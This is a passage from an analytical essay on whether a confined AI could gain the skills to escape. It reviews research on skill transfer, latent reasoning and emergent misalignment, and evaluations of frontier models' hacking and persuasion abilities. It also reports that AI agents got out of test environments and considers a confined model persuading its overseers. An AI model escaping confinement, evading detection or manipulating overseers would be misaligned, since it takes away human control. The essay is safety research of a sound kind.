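A confined model could likewise learn from documentation how its developers have configured the machine it runs on, which it can't learn from pretraining. A model that maintains its own software environment would probably receive manuals, configuration files and error messages. It could test its understanding by running commands, and keep notes on what it found. In-context learning works best on new examples of a familiar kind, and the machine would be one for a model that already knows about computers. If developers had kept the model ignorant of computers, the same documents would help it less, as talkie's attempts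 at Python suggest.

Developers can erase a skill that exists only in the context and saved files by deleting them, whereas nobody has a reliable way to remove a skill from the weights. They could clear the memory after each task and withhold documents the task doesn't require. But GPT-5.6 Sol lost about two-thirds of its score when it could not keep its reasoning and full history, so developers who want a model to finish long projects have a strong reason to let it keep its memory. They would then need to repeat their safety tests as the notes accumulate, because a test on the first day measures the model before it has learned anything about its environment.

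## Do skills carry over from unrelated training?

Developers can withhold documents from a confined model and clear its notes, but training can still give it skills that nobody meant to teach. Practising mathematics might make it better at programming. It might also combine two skills it learned separately, or infer a fact not stated in its training data. If such transfer is strong enough, premise 2 of the barrier is wrong, because a model could gain a skill without practising it or reading about it.

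### From mathematics to code

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight models trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics did not carry the improvement over to other subjects. The training method predicted transfer better than a model's size or design. Improvements from reinforcement learning usually carried over. Models that learned by imitating worked solutions improved at some other kinds of reasoning, but often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

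To check this, the researchers trained copies of the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Two others learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, one using solutions written with that model's long "thinking" mode on and the other using solutions written with it off. The table gives scores in percent.

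| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, thinking on | Imitation, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
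| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 11 points. Imitating long solutions improved the mathematics score almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but lowered the programming score by 8 points. Huan and colleagues found that imitation had changed the model's predictions far more than reinforcement learning had, even on text unrelated to mathematics. The words whose probability shifted most after reinforcement learning were logical ones such as "But" and "So", whereas after imitation they included many that were irrelevant to the task.

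The jump in planning is less impressive than it looks. All three copies scored above 65 percent, including the one that had barely improved at competition mathematics, so the original model probably knew a good deal about planning and failed to give its answers in the expected form. That would be elicitation, not a new skill. It also distorts the researchers' summary measure of transfer, which divides the average relative gain in other reasoning subjects by the average relative gain in mathematics:

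$$\text{transferability} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100$$

The copy that imitated short solutions scores 741.5 on this measure and the reinforcement-learning copy scores 79.6, although only the reinforcement-learning copy improved at programming. The separate scores are a better guide, because the 741.5 is so high only because the denominator is a small gain in mathematics and a sixfold rise in planning dominates the numerator.

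*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites two other studies of transfer. In Logic-RL, a model trained on logic puzzles improved at mathematics. Guru found that training in one subject helps most with subjects that were common in the model's pretraining data. That fits the table, where programming gained much more than medicine. Medical questions often depend on facts that a model can't learn by practising algebra. If a confined model was pretrained on a lot of code, its developer should therefore expect its programming to improve even if it then practises only mathematics.

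### More combinations than anyone could write down

Escape would require an AI to combine several skills. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to doubt that it must first practise them together. This weakens any defence of the barrier that relies on a confined AI's lack of such practice.

Their argument begins with counting. Suppose that understanding language takes 10,000 basic skills, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. The number of ways to choose four of them is

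$$\binom{10{,}000}{4} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{14}$$

The 15.1 trillion tokens that the K2 Team used for pretraining would make about 15 billion passages of 1,000 tokens. If each passage drew on ten skills, it would contain 210 sets of four skills. All the passages together would then cover at most 3.2 trillion sets, less than 1 percent of all possible sets. So a model that can handle even a tenth of the possible sets must be able to handle many that were not in its pretraining data.

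To argue that models do become competent at unseen combinations, Arora and Goyal start from a formula that other researchers had fitted to the losses of the Chinchilla models:

$$L(N, D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The rest is excess loss, which roughly halves when *N* and *D* both grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal assume that excess loss reflects misunderstanding, which simple questions could detect. Their example is a sentence in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader knows that "they" means the councillors. A model that gives the councillors and the demonstrators equal probability has an excess loss of log 2, about 0.69, on that question.

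Arora and Goyal also assume that each passage draws on a random set of skills. The passages that need a given set of four skills are then much like a random sample of all passages. So if a model gets 5 percent of all the questions wrong, its error rate can't be far above 5 percent for most sets of four. They prove a general version of this, in which competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

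The theorem is weak where it assumes that text mixes skills at random. People often write about arithmetic and programming together, but seldom about configuring a server while misleading its administrator. A model could be bad at every rare combination and still have a low average loss, because they hardly affect the average. Answering a question about a passage is also easier than doing what the passage describes. The theorem explains how a model can go far beyond the combinations it has read, but we have to test whether it can combine any two particular skills.

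### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan and colleagues ran such a test with skills that the model couldn't have seen before. They wrote 25 small functions that alter a string of characters, and gave them meaningless names. One function, here called *f*, puts a pair of marks around every character. Another, *g*, deletes any character that repeats the one before it. So *g*(aab) is ab, and *f*(*g*(aab)) is «a»«b». In the opposite order, *g*(*f*(aab)) is «a»«a»«b», because after *f* no two neighbouring characters are the same. The model had to predict such results without running any code.

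The researchers first taught an 8-billion-weight Llama model the functions one at a time, through worked examples that left out the definitions. They then trained copies of the model in different ways and tested them on combinations of functions that this later training had not used.

| Later training | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
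| Imitation of correct solutions for pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The copy that practised single functions got about 90 percent of them right. It solved almost none of the problems that combined three functions, though it should have solved about 73 percent (0.9³) if combining them took no extra skill. More than half of its answers ignored the combination and dealt with only one function, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model never ignored the combination, and most of its remaining mistakes came from getting a single function wrong.

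Yuan and colleagues think the trained model learned a new skill and didn't just become more reliable at an old one. If it had only become more reliable, the original model should catch up when given enough attempts. It did on easy problems, but on problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts.

The ability to combine also carried over to a different task, but only when the copy already knew that task's basics. In Countdown, the player gets a few numbers and has to reach a target with arithmetic. The researchers taught some copies the basics of Countdown, using only two numbers, and gave them no reinforcement learning on it. A copy with only those basics solved 17 percent of three-number problems, while one that had also practised combining string functions solved 35 percent. A copy that had practised combining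 string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

### How much combined practice does a model need?

These were artificial tasks, and researchers disagree about whether a model can learn to combine skills from scratch. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes experiments with chains of algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next problem. When the model had first seen worked examples of two-part chains, reinforcement learning made it much better at chains of three to five parts. Without those examples it didn't improve at all, though it could solve each part separately. The paper notes that this seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan's Llama model already solved about 5 percent of three-function problems before the later training, so there were some successes to reinforce.

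Models that have practised combining skills can handle more complex combinations than those they practised. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports this pattern in ordinary mathematics. It trained models on pairs of problems in which solving one required the answer to the other, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-weight model scored 40 percent after training on single problems and 69 percent after training on pairs. A 30-billion-weight model scored 58 and 78 percent. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions of shapes they had never used. The models learned balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) before deeply nested ones, and stayed weak at those nested on the right, such as 20 − (5 × (7 − 4)).

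In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model gets no practice combining skills. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 1,000 mathematics problems at a time, then tested it on problems that differed from the training problems in one of three ways.

Exploratory problems were harder versions of the kinds the model had practised. The model did well on them, although the gains varied by subject. Its score rose by 53 points on logic puzzles, from about 30 percent, and by 8 points in geometry.

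Compositional problems needed two skills that the model had practised separately. For example, after it practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial, the model was no better at finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Its score rose by only a few points on most other pairs, and by 15 points on the best. When the researchers swapped one skill in the best pairs for a neighbouring one, the gain shrank.

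Transformative problems looked familiar, but the practised method no longer worked well. One training problem asked how many five-letter words can be made from three *c*s, two *a*s and two *t*s, which the model could solve by listing cases. The test problem asked for the number of words of length *n* that can be made from three letters, with *n* − 1 copies of each. Listing cases is impractical here, but unlimited copies would give 3ⁿ words, and only three of those use one letter *n* times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. On most problems of this kind, the model scored close to zero before and after training. In one family, its score fell by 30 points from 70 percent, apparently because training had made it persist with the usual method.

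The compositional result agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding that practice with single functions isn't enough. Models combined skills better in the bouncing-object programs, whose parts could simply be joined, than in finding the common divisor of two polynomials, which takes an idea that belongs to neither skill. Many parts of an escape would be of the easier kind, since writing a tool, running it and reading the result are separate steps done in sequence.

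Developers will also deliberately give a confined model practice in combining skills if it works as an agent. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combining them. It recommends that developers favour long tasks with checkable results over training each skill separately. Developers of coding agents already use such tasks, so the argument that a confined AI can't combine its skills is weakest for these agents, which would also be the best at escaping.

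### Facts stored in the wrong place

A model also has to combine facts, and Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) explain in detail why this can fail in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts and some of the conclusions that follow from them. One rule was composition, which chains two facts together. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The training data included every individual fact and many two-step conclusions, but 5 percent of the facts were not used in any of those conclusions.

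The network had learned its training examples after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9 percent of new conclusions right. After roughly 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right, a delayed improvement known as grokking. This held only for new pairings of facts that had already appeared in some conclusion. On conclusions that relied on the 5 percent of facts that had not, it still scored zero after 2 million steps.

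Information passes through a transformer's layers in order. The network looked up Barack's wife in its early layers, so it had to look up Michelle's birth year in the later ones. The later layers stored a fact only if it had been the second step of some training example. The network had also learned the other facts, but they were stored in layers that the information had already passed through.

The network did much better at comparison, where it had to identify the older of two individuals. It succeeded even for individuals whose ages it had never compared with anyone's in training. Its early layers could look up both ages at once, so the later layers only had to compare them. Both tasks combine two facts using one rule, but testing only one would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

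Sharing weights between layers lets the later layers use the same facts as the earlier ones, and Wang and colleagues found that this helped with composition. But *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that even a network that shares weights, has grokked and has formed the right circuit may not reason about new facts as expected.

The limit applies when a model answers in one pass, without writing anything down. If it writes "Michelle" first, the name becomes part of its input and goes through every layer. Current models write out long chains of reasoning, so the limit mainly affects what they can work out without writing.

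### A city identified from its distances

Data filtering removes documents that state unwanted facts, but the remaining documents may still contain hints. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could combine such hints during training, without reasoning about them in writing.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance or direction between a known city and an unnamed one, labelled with a code such as "City 50337". One statement put Sydney 16,900 kilometres away. Each distance places the unknown city on a circle around the known one. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third shows which point is right. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement gave away the answer, and added small errors to the distances.

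When they then asked what City 50337 was, the model named the right city 56 percent of the time, averaged across five cities including Paris. It could also use what it had inferred. When they asked what people eat in the city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as alternatives, it gave the right dish a probability of 57 percent. None of the fine-tuning data mentioned a country or a dish.

Other tasks gave similar results. Models that had seen only a simple function's inputs and outputs, such as 19 and 6, could often write its definition (here, divide by 3 and round down) and find an input that gives a particular output. Other models trained on individual tosses of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 tosses to distinguish, with 90 percent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could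 tell which coin a GPT-3.5 model had seen from the probabilities it gave. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models.

The experiment with ages shows the same ability in a network trained from scratch. In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left out some individuals' ages and gave only comparisons between those individuals and others. The network inferred most of the missing ages and answered 99.3 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with a third for guessing.

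This is an exception to the idea that a model knows only what someone has told it. But the model already knew about Paris. It only had to pick one city from those it had read about, and choosing among 4,000 takes about 12 bits. It also had about 5,000 statements on each city, all with the same label and almost nothing else mixed in. In practice, hints about a filtered subject would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage anything complex enough to be dangerous, and the models did poorly on a task where two unnamed functions alternated.

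In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and Korbak (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts and asked questions that required combining two of them. Without written reasoning, the models failed when both facts were new and had appeared separately. They could succeed when one fact was familiar from pretraining or when the two had appeared together. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that a model often finds the intermediate answer that links the two facts, but its later layers then fail to use it.

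Models are quickly getting better at connecting familiar facts without writing out their reasoning. One test question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a LessWrong post, reports that Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent of such two-step questions and 7 percent of three-step ones without writing anything first. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 and 34 percent. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* found that GPT-6 Astra did much better on these questions than GPT-5.6 Sol. A filter that relied on models being unable to connect facts this way would become less effective with each new model.

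### When training changes a disposition

A model can also learn about its own behaviour from training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models can describe the behaviour they are trained to display, even when the training examples demonstrate it without describing it. This is related to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. In the best-known case, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. In unrelated conversations, it then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans.

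The fine-tuning that produced emergent misalignment gave the model no new skill. The model could already write insecure code and give bad advice, and the fine-tuning made it more inclined to. The result therefore doesn't prove that narrow training has unpredictable effects on what a model can do, as people sometimes claim. Escape takes ability, inclination and opportunity, and emergent misalignment affects only the inclination. It is a reason to worry about confined systems, but it isn't evidence against the bootstrapping barrier.

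### The theorems of 2026

Training can teach models to do more than repeat and rearrange what they have read, since in 2026 they solved many problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes several in his October post *The Mathocalypse*. OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some notoriously difficult problems exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. In December, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* The question was whether every bounded linear transformation of a certain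 infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself, and the model constructed one that doesn't.

These successes extended beyond a few convenient areas. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. AI was not mainly finding counterexamples, which made up a smaller share of its results than of human ones.

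The near-zero scores on transformative problems in *OMEGA* came from a model with 7 billion weights and 1,000 practice problems, so they are weak evidence of what AI can invent in 2026. A defender of the barrier can no longer argue that an AI could never invent an escape method nobody has described.

But mathematics is probably the subject in which models have had the most practice. They have read a huge amount of it, and Huan and colleagues point out that it became popular for training because its problems are well defined and a computer can easily check the answers. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was new, but the model that found it already had the skill of proving things. It was like a lock-picker who has opened thousands of locks and then opens one that no one else could. Her achievement is remarkable, but we would still expect her to have been helpless if she had never seen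 a mechanism of any kind.

The theorems show that a model can get further than most of its teachers by using components it has mastered, but not that it can do without those components. The best evidence on whether it can is still talkie's poor attempts at Python. For a confined AI, the practical question is which components its ordinary work has already given it. If that work is programming, it will have practised reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess. Finding a fault that nobody has found before may then be no harder for it than finding a new proof.

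## Did frontier models become able hackers without being taught?

Claude Mythos Preview is the most direct real case of a model picking up escape-relevant skills from ordinary training. Anthropic announced this general-purpose language model in April 2026 and considered it so good at hacking that the company first gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, who could use it to repair their own software.

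In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published on Anthropic's website, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They call the skills a "downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If that is the whole explanation, a developer who confines a model and trains it only to program should expect it to learn hacking too.

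### What the model could do

An attacker has to find a vulnerability, a fault that lets someone misuse a system, and then develop an exploit, a program that uses the fault. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, was good at finding faults but almost always failed to exploit them. It produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts from faults it had found in the Firefox browser. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

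They also had the model look for unknown faults, in conditions much like those of a confined learner. They put a program and its source code in a container (a sealed-off software environment) with no internet connection, and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail, and ran the program to check. It found faults in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Searching OpenBSD took 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000.

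The model can't have remembered these faults from its training data, because nobody had reported them. But it had almost certainly read about many similar ones. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, notes that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of fault.

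The way the model exploited faults is better evidence of invention. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, quote Seunghyun Lee, who helped build one of the tests they used. Lee and another expert had privately discussed a plan for a particular exploit and quickly dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out the same plan, although no information about the technique was public. The model had no description of the method to learn from, but it did have plenty of the component skills.

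### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Anthropic's statement rules out only that the company set out to teach the model these skills. The model may still have read about them or practised something very similar. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* made the much stronger claim that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security-related tasks at all. Anthropic's earlier work gives reason to doubt this claim.

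Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) described Claude's hacking skills up to that point as "byproducts of developing generally useful AI assistants". But a small research team had deliberately made a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, better at finding and repairing vulnerabilities and at testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. Given ten attempts at each of a set of hacking-competition problems, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent, while a model from February 2025 had solved 35.9 percent. We can't tell how much of this improvement came from the security training, because Sonnet 4.5 was also a better model in general.

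Anthropic said it would keep improving its models' defensive skills, and it announced Mythos Preview six months later. If it gave Mythos Preview similar training, the model had practised finding faults but not exploiting them. This would fit the wording of the April statement, which follows a discussion of exploits. It would also make the result less surprising, since finding a fault and proving that it is real is part of the work of exploiting it.

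| Kind of teaching | Did Mythos Preview have it? |
|---|---|
| Reading about vulnerabilities and exploits | Almost certainly, since web text and public code contain a great deal about both |
| Practice at programming and debugging | Yes, since Anthropic credits improvements in coding |
| Practice at finding vulnerabilities | Probably, since Anthropic had trained an earlier model to do it |
| Deliberate training in developing exploits | No, according to Anthropic |

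Even without security training, the model would have practiced finding faults by debugging. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made it better at repairing vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them.

The Mythos case is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to develop exploits without being taught to. It is much weaker evidence against premise 2, that skills come only from practice or outside knowledge, because the model had a lot of both. To separate the explanations, a developer would have to train the same frontier model again without the security material. The closest experiment, by Roland and colleagues, used small models and didn't test this skill.

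Later models will probably be a less clean test of whether models learn to hack without being taught. Researchers have since published two large sets of exploit problems that can be scored largely automatically, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. Developers who want to sell their models to defenders have a strong reason to train on such problems. We shouldn't assume that a later model's hacking skill is a by-product of other training unless its developer says so.

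### Where the improvement came

The size of the improvement depends on what the test counts. The table combines results from Carlini and colleagues and from Cheng and colleagues. For the last two rows, the models tried to crash about 1,000 open-source projects through roughly 7,000 entry points, and the researchers graded each crash by how much control it could give an attacker.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
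|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: exploits for 898 known faults, with two hours for each | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: complete success on 41 known faults in a browser component | 0 | 21 |
| Open-source projects: crashes in the two mildest grades | 250–275 | 595 |
| Open-source projects: crashes giving full control | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many mild crashes as Opus 4.6. It also caused ten crashes of the most serious grade, while Opus 4.6 caused none. If we counted only the serious crashes, the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly, as we would expect with a threshold metric.

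However, the scoring doesn't explain everything. ExploitBench gives partial credit for 16 separate abilities on the way to a complete exploit, and the partial scores still show a real gap at one stage. Cheng and colleagues report that every model could trigger the faults, and that models since Opus 4.6 could make some progress from there. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the browser component's internal barrier, which limits the damage a fault can do. It did so for more than half the faults. Opus 4.6 had most of the earlier abilities but got stuck at this barrier.

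### Sixteen steps, twenty-two steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has measured how far models get through a longer attack. Its test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

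We can check whether these figures fit a simple chain, in which every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. If the chance of success at each step is *p*, the model completes at least *k* steps with probability *pᵏ*. Adding these up gives the average number of steps completed:

$$\text{average} = \sum_{k=1}^{32} p^k = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

An average of 16 steps implies a *p* of about 0.954, and an average of 22 implies about 0.976. The chance of finishing is *p*³², so we can compare the chain's predictions with what happened.

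| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| Success per step implied by that average | 95.4% | 97.6% |
| Predicted chance of finishing | 22% | 46% |
| Attempts that finished | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Predicted average for unfinished attempts | 12 steps | 13 steps |
| Actual average for unfinished attempts | 16 steps | About 18 steps |

Both models finished less often than the chain predicts. With only ten attempts each, this could be bad luck. A model with a 22 percent chance of finishing would fail all ten about 8 percent of the time, and one with a 46 percent chance would finish three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

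On average, the unfinished attempts got much further than they would have if every step were equally hard, because many would then have ended early. This suggests that the early steps were easy for both models and that some of the later ones were much harder.

For example, suppose Opus 4.6 could always complete the first 16 steps and never the 17th. It would average 16 steps and never finish, as it did. Now suppose Mythos Preview could complete the 17th step 40 percent of the time, and that three-quarters of the attempts that got past it went on to finish, while the rest stopped after 24 steps. It would finish 30 percent of its attempts, and its average would be

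$$0.6 \times 16 + 0.3 \times 32 + 0.1 \times 24 = 21.6$$

which is very close to the real result. These numbers are invented, and other patterns would fit too. But in this example the whole improvement comes from getting past one obstacle and the steps behind it. That would make the next jump hard to predict from the average, because a model stuck at step 16 might be one idea away from finishing or might have several more obstacles ahead.

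Some attempts may also have ended because they ran out of tokens. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. A higher limit would probably have raised its score without any change to the model.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. That difference could easily be chance. But the newer version also finished another simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that one before. AISI concludes that ability can jump notably between versions of the same model. A safety test of a confined model could therefore be out of date after further training.

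The test was easier than attacking a well-run company because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but that the test couldn't establish whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### A leap, or slightly early?

Whether Mythos Preview was a leap depends on how fast models were already improving. AISI tracks this with a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold per year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

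AISI says it is unclear whether these models' results were an isolated break from the earlier trend or part of a new, faster one. Its test had also become too easy to measure their ability precisely. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model develops exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI explains that several of the early comparisons that found the two models about equal used a weaker version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models were close to the maximum score.

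It is harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was a leap in finding vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerabilities reported across 21 notable organisations in May 2026 were 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model to the organisations in its repair programme, so the increase may reflect how hard people were looking. Earlier models might have found many of the same faults with the same budget. When the maintainers of curl tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, though curl is heavily checked and other AI tools had already examined it.

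Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting faults, while earlier models were already very good at finding them, which fits the other results. Someone projecting the trend forward would have expected exploit skills like these in about November 2026, but they arrived in April. That trend counts against the idea that the skill appeared without precursor, but a seven-month error is large for a developer whose safety plan depends on the forecast.

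### A network with no planted way in

The Last Ones contained a deliberate route for models to find. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate route. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the aim was to test whether models could find a way in themselves.

Frontier models did become able hackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the counts at 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A model with a 75 percent success rate would have about a 3 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2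 Astra's rate is probably higher. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

The models received a goal and no instructions for reaching it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks. A typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

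AISI lists many caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to attacks. One standard security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest updates. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

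The absence of anyone responding is the most important of these for a confined AI, since its overseers would presumably be watching. The security company Irregular tested evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, separately. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports almost the same evasion score for GPT-6 Astra (52 percent) as for GPT-5.6 Sol (51 percent), even though Astra broke into Zero Energy every time and Sol never did. Astra also had no success against fully hardened targets.

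Irregular's other scores resemble the pattern in the Mythos results. On single network-attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 100. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, they scored 85 and 100 percent. These differences are small compared with the change on Zero Energy, where the older model always failed and the newer one always succeeded. The tests used different tasks, so we can't calculate one result from the other, but a long attack would magnify differences of this size.

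AISI's results are strong evidence that frontier models now have hacking skills relevant to escape. But AISI measured what the Astra models could do, not how they had learned it, so the results don't help determine whether those skills came from general training. The concern extends beyond simulations, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments.

### Persuasion depends more on targeted training

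Hacking may gain more than most skills from a model's general improvement, because it overlaps so heavily with programming. For comparison, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and measured how far their opinions moved on a 100-point scale.

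Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in training computation moving opinions by about 1.6 points more. Two versions of GPT-4o released several months apart differed by about 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. The versions shared the same basic model, so the difference probably came from later training.

The researchers then tried to make models more persuasive. Training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 percent, and changing the instructions in the prompt increased it by up to 27 percent. The most effective training used records of earlier conversations to teach a second model which replies were likely to change someone's mind, and that model chose among possible replies. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

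A developer can therefore have more influence over how well a model persuades than over how well it hacks. Much of the improvement in persuasion came from feedback on real conversations, which a confined model can't collect unless its developers let it talk to people and measure the results. A model trained only to program would probably learn much less about persuasion than about finding and exploiting faults.

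But prompting made the models more persuasive without any new practice. One of the best instructions was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, which suggests that the models already had some persuasive ability that ordinary prompts didn't elicit. A confined model could use the same approach in any conversation with an overseer. It might not work, though, because the experiment measured changes in volunteers' political opinions. Unlike those volunteers, an overseer who knows not to grant an AI access has a reason to resist.

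## Would anyone see the ability coming?

Even a weak barrier is useful if developers know when it is about to fail. If they could tell that their next model could escape, they could strengthen its confinement first or decide not to train it. In practice they rely mostly on tests. When a model fails every test of a dangerous ability, they infer that it lacks the ability and is safe to run.

### How developers argue from inability

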